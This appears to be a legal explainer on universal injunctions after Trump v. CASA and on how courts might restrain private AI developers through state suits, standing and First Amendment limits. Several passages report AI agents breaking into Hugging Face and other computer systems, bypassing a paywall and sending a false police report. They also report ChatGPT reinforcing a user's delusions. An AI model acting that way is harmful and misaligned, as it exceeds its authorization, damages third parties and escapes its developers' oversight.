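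Justice Thomas, who had criticized universal injunctions since the travel ban litigation, defended the ruling in a concurrence joined by Justice Gorsuch. He agreed that the lack of any historical tradition of protecting nonparties settled the question. There are also practical arguments against universal injunctions. Challengers can sue in several courts and need only one win to block a policy nationwide, so the government has to win every case. They can also choose sympathetic judges, and rushed appeals then reach the Supreme Court. Sotomayor conceded that there may be good reasons to avoid universal injunctions in typical cases. Barrett described these arguments but said the Court could not use them to decide what Congress had authorized in 1789.

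### How often judges have issued them

The Congressional Research Service counts cases in which a federal court barred the government from applying a policy to anyone. It warns that no single count can be definitive, because the term "nationwide injunction" has no precise legal meaning. An article in the Harvard Law Review gives lower figures.

| Administration | Congressional Research Service | Harvard Law Review |
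|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | – | 6 |
| Obama | – | 12 |
| Trump, first term | 86 | 64 |
| Biden | 28 | 14 (first three years) |
| Trump, second term | 50 (to June 27, 2026) | – |

Of the 50 cases in Trump's second term, 34 came in the five months before *CASA* and 16 in the year after it. Fourteen of the 34 earlier injunctions were still in force a year after the ruling, including the one in the 2025 *Washington v. Trump*. Courts had thrown out five others, but only one of those decisions relied even partly on *CASA*.

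The fall from 34 to 16 probably overstates the effect of the ruling. The Congressional Research Service excludes class actions certified by the time of the injunction, and cases where a judge set aside an agency's action without also issuing an injunction. Its count therefore omits plaintiffs who switched to those methods, even if they stopped a policy everywhere. Trump also issued fewer executive orders in the second period.

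### When only a nationwide order will protect the plaintiff

A federal court can still give plaintiffs complete relief, meaning whatever order is needed to repair their own injury, even if it also benefits others. Barrett reasoned that a pregnant woman challenging the citizenship order would get complete relief from an injunction covering only her own child, because protecting other people's children would not make her any better off.

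The states had a stronger argument for a nationwide order because they stood to lose federal money for benefits programs and families move between states. They said that if the citizenship order applied in only some states, officials would have to check where each child was born and the immigration status of the parents. The government suggested narrower orders, such as one covering all children living in the states that had sued, and the Supreme Court left the choice to the lower courts.

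In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld Coughenour's nationwide injunction because people move between states, and a narrower one would have left the plaintiff states with unavoidable harm. The federal appeals court in Boston largely upheld the Massachusetts injunction later that year.

Sohoni argues that complete relief covers two kinds of cases. In some, the government's action cannot be divided, such as the decision whether to put a citizenship question on the census form. In others, a narrower order is possible in theory but unworkable in practice. She puts the 2017 travel ban in the second group because the Ninth Circuit kept Robart's order nationwide partly for lack of a workable alternative.

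That is a plausible defense of the 2017 order, but a judge applying *CASA* might reject it. Washington and Minnesota based their right to sue on injuries to their public universities. An order to admit those universities' students, scholars and staff at any airport might have repaired the injuries without suspending the ban for everyone else. The Supreme Court's June 2017 compromise made a similar exemption, although it also covered people with ties to Americans who had not sued. States bringing the same case today would do better to show wider losses, or to use another route as well.

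Complete relief is also the most a court may grant, and plaintiffs are not entitled to it. Thomas and Gorsuch said that plaintiffs must sometimes accept less. They did not explain when, as Sohoni (2025) complained in *Trump v. CASA and the Future of the Universal Injunction*. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the nationwide scope of an injunction against Trump's tariffs. The Supreme Court then held the tariffs unlawful in February 2026, which ended them for everyone.

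A limited order may not survive either. In August 2026, the Supreme Court lifted a Massachusetts judge's order blocking new restrictions on mail-in ballots in 23 states and the District of Columbia, according to Law360's *High Court Lifts Block On Mail-In Ballot Changes*.

### Suing on behalf of everyone affected

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a group too large for its members to sue together, common questions of law or fact, and representatives with typical claims who will protect the others' interests. If a judge certifies a nationwide class, an injunction protecting the class can stop a policy everywhere.

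Opponents of the citizenship order took this route. On July 10, 2025, 13 days after *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class of children who stood to lose citizenship and blocked the order for all of them. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Trump v. Barbara* on June 30, 2026, and the order never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains that five justices found that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that it was unlawful but relied on a federal statute.

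A judge may not have to certify a class before issuing a temporary order. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, decided six weeks before *CASA*, the Supreme Court temporarily barred the government from deporting a group of detainees even though no court had certified them as a class. Just Security's *Pathways to "Universal" Relief After Trump v. CASA* notes that a district judge in a related case provisionally certified a class within hours. A class action that moved that quickly could achieve much of what Robart's TRO did in 2017.

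Class actions suit some disputes better than others. Every child in the citizenship case raised the same legal question, but Morrison points out that workers dismissed by a federal agency may have different contracts and rights. The two sides may then spend months exchanging evidence about whether the workers belong in one class. If the class loses, the ruling can also bind all its members, including those who would have preferred to sue on their own.

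### Setting aside the agency's action

Barrett expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts vacate an agency's action, which would set it aside for everyone. A stay under section 705 of the Act could provide the early relief that a temporary restraining order gave the states in 2017.

Courts have used both remedies since *CASA*. By the summer of 2025, two district courts had relied on section 705 to suspend policies universally. In 2026, a federal court in Rhode Island vacated policies that had frozen important immigration decisions for citizens of 39 countries and paused asylum applications altogether. In *Immigration Ruling Maps Alternative To Universal Injunctions*, the lawyer Kemal Hepsen recommends that case as a model for other challengers.

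The president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so plaintiffs cannot use it to set aside an executive order directly, but they can challenge what agencies do to carry the order out. In 2017, the states might have been able to challenge the instructions that put the travel ban into practice at consulates and airports.

The Supreme Court could still close this route. The Act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and scholars disagree about whether that means cancelling a rule for everyone or refusing to apply it to the plaintiff. Sohoni argues that courts were granting universal relief within a few decades of the Act's passage in 1946, and that practice after 1946 should count if practice after 1789 counted in *CASA*. Ilan Wurman of the University of Minnesota reaches the opposite conclusion from two 1938 statutes that used the same phrase. According to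 the abstract reproduced in *Wurman on "Set Aside"* (Solum 2026), one statute let courts set aside a regulation only as it applied to the person challenging it, and Congress changed the wording of the other to avoid giving individual judges the power to grant universal relief.

Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett have expressed doubts about vacatur, while Kavanaugh has defended it at length and Alito has called Gorsuch's view "a sea change in administrative law". Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration asked the Supreme Court to settle the question in October 2026.

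### One company and one model

A plaintiff suing a private developer may not need any of these routes. Barrett illustrated complete relief with the example of a woman who sues her neighbor for playing loud music at all hours. A judge can help her only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down or off, which also gives everyone else on the street some quiet. Barrett accepted this because the benefit to the others is incidental.

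Whether a hosted model resembles the loud music depends on how it injures the plaintiff. If a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation against someone, the developer could probably filter out those answers and leave the service running for everyone else. A judge who shut down the whole model would be ordering more than the plaintiff needed.

A hospital might instead fear that criminals will use a new model to break into its computers. Closing the hospital's own account would not help, and the developer cannot reliably tell in advance which of its millions of users will attack. If the hospital had a valid legal claim, the judge might have to restrict the model for every user to protect one plaintiff, and *CASA* would not forbid that order.

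The developer could still argue about how much the order should restrict. Barrett repeated the rule that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than is necessary to give the plaintiff complete relief. A company might offer to disable the model's hacking abilities, or to limit them to customers whose identities it has checked. The judge would then have to decide whether those limits were enough or whether the model had to be blocked entirely. Publishing an open-weight model leaves less room for compromise because the developer cannot control who copies the files afterward.

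*CASA* matters to private defendants because, as Morrison notes, its limit comes from the powers of federal courts and so applies whoever the defendant is. A developer could cite it against a plaintiff who proved a small personal injury and then asked for an order protecting the general public. But some statutes may give judges wider powers. Sohoni lists antitrust law among the areas the Court left open, citing two 2025 Ninth Circuit decisions in cases that the video game company Epic Games brought against Google and Apple.

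Normally only the plaintiff who won the injunction could enforce it, so a second hospital would have to file its own suit. It might have an easier time than a second plaintiff suing the government, because courts sometimes hold a private company to a finding it lost on in an earlier case, even when the new plaintiff took no part in that case. The Supreme Court has barred plaintiffs from relying on earlier findings in this way against the United States.

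### How far the order would reach

Barrett preferred the term "universal injunction" to "nationwide injunction" because the objection concerned whom an order protects, not where it applies. A federal court with power over a defendant can control its conduct outside the court's district, or even abroad. She cited *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), in which the Supreme Court let a federal court in Texas hear a case against an American selling fake Bulova watches in Mexico City. A federal judge in San Francisco could therefore order a California developer to withdraw a model throughout the United States, and perhaps worldwide, if protecting the plaintiff required it.

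State courts can also issue orders about a defendant's conduct outside the state. *CASA* does not bind them when they use their own powers, because it interprets a statute about federal courts. Barrett acknowledged that some state courts in the nineteenth century had blocked a tax for a whole community after a single taxpayer sued, but she thought this was little evidence of the power of federal courts.

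Whether a state court can issue such an order depends first on its power over the developer. A court in the state where the developer is incorporated or has its main place of business can hear almost any claim against it. A court in another state usually needs a connection between the claim and what the developer did in that state, such as selling the model to local customers.

The state's law must also cover the conduct. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a dispute over damages for a repainted car, the Supreme Court said a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states. A developer would make a similar argument if a Minnesota judge tried to stop it from serving customers in Texas. The argument is weaker in California if the developer tests, approves and launches its model there, because the judge would be applying California law to decisions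 made in California.

A court outside the developer's home state would therefore be more likely to order the developer to block local users. Companies can estimate a user's location from an internet address or billing details, though people can disguise where they are. Such a block might be enough if the claim is that a chatbot harms the state's own consumers. It would do little for a hospital in Minneapolis that feared an attack, because the attacker could use the model from any other state. The hospital would have good reason to sue where the developer is based.

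## On what legal ground could a court stop a private AI developer?

A court could stop a private developer only if the developer was breaking, or about to break, a law that applies to private companies. Washington State won in 2017 by showing that the government had probably denied people due process, an argument that nobody can make against OpenAI or Google. The most likely alternatives are state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. In 2026 Florida and a group of nonprofits used such laws to seek limits on the development of new models, but neither had won an order by mid-November. A California judge did grant an emergency order against OpenAI in April, but it concerned one man's ChatGPT account.

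### Why the 2017 argument fails against a company

The Fifth Amendment restricts the federal government, and the Fourteenth restricts the states. They bind a private company only in rare cases, such as when it performs a function that traditionally only governments perform, or when the government has compelled it to act (*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, Supreme Court, 2019). In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that YouTube had become so important to public debate that it must obey the First Amendment. A constitutional claim against an AI developer would probably fail too, since building software has never been a function that only governments perform.

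The states in 2017 could also ask the judge to block an official act, the travel ban. No federal law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model, so there is no approval for a court to suspend. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks, but it has no mandatory timeline or penalties, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

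California's 2025 law on frontier models goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer still does not need the state's approval to release a model.

### Which claims could replace it

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue under it over a violation of almost any other law. A judge can enjoin a company that "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so the plaintiff need not wait for a release. Private plaintiffs can win injunctions and get their money back, but they can't win damages. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that they can seek an injunction protecting the general public. A federal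 court would find such an injunction hard to grant after *CASA*.

Other states have consumer protection laws that attorneys general mostly use against deception. These laws suit a case about advertising better than one about a dangerous model, because a company can stop deceiving people by changing what it tells them. A developer that publicly warns about its own products is also hard to sue for deception, though its warnings might help a plaintiff with a different claim by showing that it knew of the danger.

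A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as clean water or an open road. Courts have long used injunctions to end nuisances, but they disagree about whether selling a product can be one. In 2017 a California appeals court partly upheld a judgment that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning in part that a manufacturer does not control a product after selling it. That reasoning would help the developer of an open-weight model, but the developer of a hosted model still controls it after release.

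Product liability law lets people sue over injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. They usually seek money after the injury, though an ongoing injury can justify an injunction. Someone a model has not yet harmed has no product liability claim. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

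Some plaintiffs could rely on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets the victim of a hack seek an injunction as well as damages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company in that position has a concrete injury, but it would have difficulty proving intent. The statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and OpenAI could argue that nobody there told the agents to break in. Even if the victim won, a judge might order OpenAI to contain its agents better rather than to stop building models.

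Developers would also raise free speech defenses against most of these claims.

### The order that locked one account

A woman whom the court record calls Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on April 9, 2026. She said that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. He had used it to produce dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. He had also used it to encode a death threat. Police arrested him in January on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but on April 8 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail.

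OpenAI had already received warnings about him. Its safety systems flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologized for the inconvenience. In November Doe reported him by name. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she said it took no action that she could see.

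Doe made six claims, including product liability and unfair competition. Her lawyer, Moghaddas (2026), in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, relied on negligence alone for the emergency request. Under California law, a company can be negligent if it exposes someone to an unreasonable risk from another person's foreseeable conduct. Moghaddas argued that OpenAI had done so by designing its GPT-4o model to validate users' delusions, by failing to warn Doe, and by giving the man his account back. The application asked the judge to order OpenAI to:

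- block the man from ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products;
- make sure he had not opened new accounts;
- tell Doe if he tried to get back in;
- alert the police and other possible victims if it had reason to think he threatened anyone;
- preserve his chat logs and give them to Doe.

OpenAI suspended the account before the hearing and promised some steps to prevent new accounts, "pending a full review". Doe still wanted an order because the company had suspended and reinstated the account before.

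On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order (TRO) that kept the account locked until May 6, when the court was to consider a longer injunction. He also told OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

Doe's request was unusually easy to grant. She could name the person she feared, he had already threatened her, and closing his account would put almost no burden on OpenAI. Moghaddas pointed out that the company closes accounts routinely and argued that, for the same reason, Doe should not have to post a bond. Doe did not ask the judge to restrict ChatGPT for anyone else, although its design was part of her claim. California judges weigh the harm to each side, and a broader restriction would have harmed OpenAI far more.

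### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten counts under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and for negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Uthmeier wants an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state mainly accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

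OpenAI first moved the case to federal court. It argued that Florida's claims raised a federal question because they referred to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. On July 10 the state asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back to state court because it had sued only under Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

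By September 28 the case was back in Highlands County, and Uthmeier asked the court there for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he also wants it to order OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate the chatbot is. He also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person and to features that prolong conversations.

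To show that OpenAI cannot control its models, the state cited the Hugging Face break-in, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

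Uthmeier's lawyers argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such an order, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI's public statements are weak evidence that it consents to the order, because a company can consistently support a rule for everyone and oppose an order that stops only that company.

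OpenAI also said it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with more safeguards. The pause might persuade a judge that there is no emergency, but the company could end it whenever it chose. In *Doe*, Judge Kahn issued an order even though OpenAI had already suspended the account. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

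Florida's strongest claims do not naturally support its most ambitious request. A judge can order OpenAI to correct its advertising if it misled Floridians about ChatGPT, and to stop collecting children's data illegally if it has done so. But neither violation makes it unlawful to train the next model. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Winter*, where the Navy's alleged failure to prepare an impact statement did not mean it had to stop using sonar.

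The public nuisance claim fits better because it concerns the danger itself, but Florida based that claim on the release of ChatGPT in the state without proper safeguards. Florida would have to explain why one of its courts should control training elsewhere. The judge would also have to define "independent guardrails" precisely enough for OpenAI to know when it could resume work.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then reinforcing their delusions and giving them dangerous advice. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT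 safety risks* (2026). Such an order could become a ban in practice, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They seek an injunction that would bar each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than its best system on the filing date. It would also bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling their existing products.

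The nonprofits sued under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the companies' practices create a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems;
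- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can break free of their developers.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By November 13, no defendant had filed an answer and no judge had ruled.

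Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in, which the nonprofits say OpenAI did not discover until days later. They also say that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

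They then quote the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

These statements are useful evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but they vary in weight. Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Companies selling shares must tell investors about serious risks, even unlikely ones. An executive who says AI may end in disaster has not admitted that any particular model is unlawful.

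The break-ins are better evidence of a nuisance because they have already happened. But they mainly support an order about how companies test and contain agents. To justify a freeze, the nonprofits must show that no lesser order would work. They argue that the companies do not understand their systems well enough to control them, and that the danger will grow with the systems' abilities. If the judge accepts this, a limit on capability makes some sense. It would still be hard to enforce, because the judge might have to decide whether a new model that is better at mathematics but worse at hacking is "more capable" than the old one.

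The companies could also ask the judge to leave the matter to lawmakers. California courts can decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex economic policy or a regulator's work. Freezing five of the world's leading AI developers would surely count as economic policy. The nonprofits could reply that nobody will act if the court declines to, because no regulator has the power to approve or block models.

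### Who has standing to sue

Doe easily showed that she had been injured, but the nonprofits fear a catastrophe that has not happened, so they would probably lack standing in federal court.

The leading case on standing to sue over a future injury is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would use it to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fears depended on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this particular law, that a special court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that it would pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. Some had paid to travel abroad to talk in person, but the Court said they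 could not create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

Someone who fears that a future model will help terrorists build a weapon has to make a similar chain of guesses. But the Court acknowledged that a "substantial risk" of harm has sometimes been enough, and a risk can be substantial even if it is small for each person. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge an exemption for a chemical that damages the ozone layer, because the exemption would probably cause skin cancer in two to four of the group's nearly half a million members. The group had numerical estimates based on established science, but nobody can calculate the risk from an unreleased AI model that way. Amodei's 25% is a personal judgment about the future of AI in general.

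Advocacy groups used to be able to sue in federal court also by claiming that the defendant's conduct had forced them to divert staff and money from other work. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups opposed to abortion made this argument when they challenged looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. They had paid for studies and public education about the drug's risks. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant does.

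The nonprofits suing the AI companies also say they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threats from advancing models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But they sued in a California state court, which does not have to follow the federal rules on standing.

California voters tightened the state's own rule in 2004. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a diversion of resources can satisfy this test. The insurer Aetna had discouraged doctors from referring patients to out-of-network surgery centers. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising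 doctors about it. The court accepted that this time could count as lost money or property because the association was responding to a threat to its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit would not have counted.

Under that decision the nonprofits have a reasonable argument for standing, but the AI companies can attack it in two ways. First, they can ask what each group would otherwise have done with its resources. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risks, so it may find it harder to show a diversion than a group that dropped other projects. Second, they could ask the California court to narrow its rule. The 2004 measure was meant to require the kind of injury that federal courts require, and the court relied partly on federal decisions that *Hippocratic Medicine* has since narrowed. Until the court changes its rule, trial judges in California have to follow the 2023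 decision.

Moving the case to federal court would not help the companies much, because a federal judge who found that the nonprofits lacked standing would usually send the case back to state court.

### Why an attorney general has the better chance

California's attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing any injury or loss. This advantage over private plaintiffs matters even more for public nuisance claims. A private person in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way, and a disaster that threatens everybody equally would not meet that requirement. The nonprofits may avoid this rule by treating the nuisance as an unfair business practice, but the companies are likely to object. A public prosecutor does not need to show a special injury, because the claim belongs to the public.

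An attorney general may also have less to prove at the start. When a California government body seeks an injunction that a statute specifically allows, and is reasonably likely to win, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. The California Supreme Court set out this rule in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. A developer facing a freeze could probably show this, and the judge would then compare the actual harm to each side. Florida courts presume irreparable harm when the government seeks an injunction to protect the public.

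The bond requirement, which could defeat an advocacy group's request, is also less of an obstacle for a state. California does not require the state to post a bond, and Florida judges can waive the requirement for their state.

Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, which helps when the company that built a model holds the evidence about it. Some can also bring criminal charges. Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

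In federal court, a state can sue a private company on behalf of its residents if their health or economic welfare is at stake. It generally cannot sue the federal government this way, which is one reason Washington State relied in 2017 on injuries to its own universities, which had scholars stranded abroad. A state attorney general suing an AI developer could rely on harm to residents without showing that the state's own institutions were injured.

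The attorneys general of California and Delaware have additional legal power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. Before they let the company restructure in October 2025, they obtained safety commitments, including one that lets a committee of the charity's board halt a model's release. If OpenAI broke those commitments, either attorney general could probably ask a court to enforce them. They don't have this power over Google or Meta, because neither is controlled by a charity.

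Attorneys general have their own priorities, though, and most state suits so far focus mainly on children and consumers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares them to earlier consumer protection litigation that won $942 million from Meta. A state that could get a large payment and better parental controls might well settle for those and drop its request to restrict new models.

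## Would an order against releasing a model restrict speech?

An order against releasing a model could restrict speech, depending on what the judge forbids. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would do little to prevent an order keeping a developer's AI agents out of other people's computers. A ban on publishing a model's weights would be much easier to challenge, because judges are especially wary of banning publication.

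The First Amendment restricts only the government, but that includes courts, so a company can use it to resist an injunction that a private plaintiff requested. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court threw out an injunction that a real estate broker had won against a community group's leaflets about his business.

### Why courts distrust bans on future speech

A prior restraint is a government order, such as an injunction, that forbids expression before it happens. Someone who breaks a law against certain speech can argue at trial that the law is unconstitutional, but someone who disobeys an injunction can usually be punished for contempt even if the judge should never have issued it. An injunction can keep people silent for months before any court finally decides whether their speech was illegal. For this reason, courts presume that prior restraints are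 unconstitutional.

The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), began as a public nuisance suit. A state judge had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper under a law that treated "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" papers as nuisances. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the newspaper but said the government could still block publication in a few cases, such as to keep the sailing dates of troopships secret in wartime. Plaintiffs therefore can't avoid the First Amendment by suing AI developers for public nuisance.

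The presumption also makes it harder to get a temporary restraining order (TRO) without notice. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a TRO against a white supremacist group's rallies because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group. If a model's release counts as speech, the developer's lawyers should normally get a chance to argue before a judge blocks the release.

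### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the federal government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing technical information about hydrogen bombs. *The Progressive* had sent the Department of Energy an article by freelance writer Howard Morland and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a TRO. The government sued the next day, and Judge Robert Warren granted the TRO on March 9 after hearing both sides.

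In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren first temporarily restrained a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then replaced that order with a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press but that a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

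He also had to explain why the government should win when it had lost the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren pointed out that the history described events at least three years old and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. He thought the most important difference was that Congress had passed a law against disclosing nuclear weapons data, but he added that he would have issued the injunction even without that law.

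In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already out. Two government reports, one of which revealed all three of the bomb's key design concepts, had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years. Newspapers and magazines had also printed parts of the information. Warren refused in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), finding that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that no other article explained all three concepts in detail. Other newspapers later published the information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

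No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, so his decision is a weak precedent. It is still useful to someone who fears a catastrophe from AI, because Warren accepted some doubt about whether the harm would happen given how large it could be. But he had a finished article to read, and experts could point to the dangerous passages. A judge asked to block a model's release would have to predict what it might produce for millions of users.

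### When source code is speech

Releasing a model can involve publishing its source code or weights, showing people its output, or running it as a service. Courts have said the most about source code, the program text that people write.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classified it as a munition and told him he needed a license to export it. Under later rules, putting such a program on the internet could count as exporting it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer, but Fletcher rejected the claim that any such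 function removes protection for the ideas the code expresses.

The licensing system in *Bernstein* also lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires when officials review speech in advance. The officials must decide quickly, a court must be able to review their decision promptly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to suppress the speech. A plaintiff seeking an injunction against an AI developer already has to go to court and prove its case, so this part of the ruling is a bigger problem for a licensing agency than for a judge.

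The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before that panel ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that encryption source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, film studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. In 2001, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that computer programs can be speech but upheld an injunction against posting this one. It distinguished DeCSS from a recipe or a blueprint, which has no effect until a person understands and acts on it. A computer can carry out a program's instructions after a single click, and the results can spread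 around the world.

The court therefore applied a more lenient test than the one for restrictions aimed at what speech expresses, which must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Restrictions aimed at what a program does need only serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A Fifth Circuit judge later cited *Corley* in a dissent about files for 3D-printed guns.

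### Whether weights are speech

The code cases do not settle whether model weights are speech, because people don't write or read weights the way they write and read source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Even a skilled engineer can't look through billions of numbers and understand what they mean.

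A developer might answer that researchers learn a great deal by studying published weights. Rozenshtein replies with an argument that the law professor Orin Kerr made about *Junger*, that a padlock isn't speech just because you can learn how it works by taking it apart. Otherwise, almost any object would count as speech.

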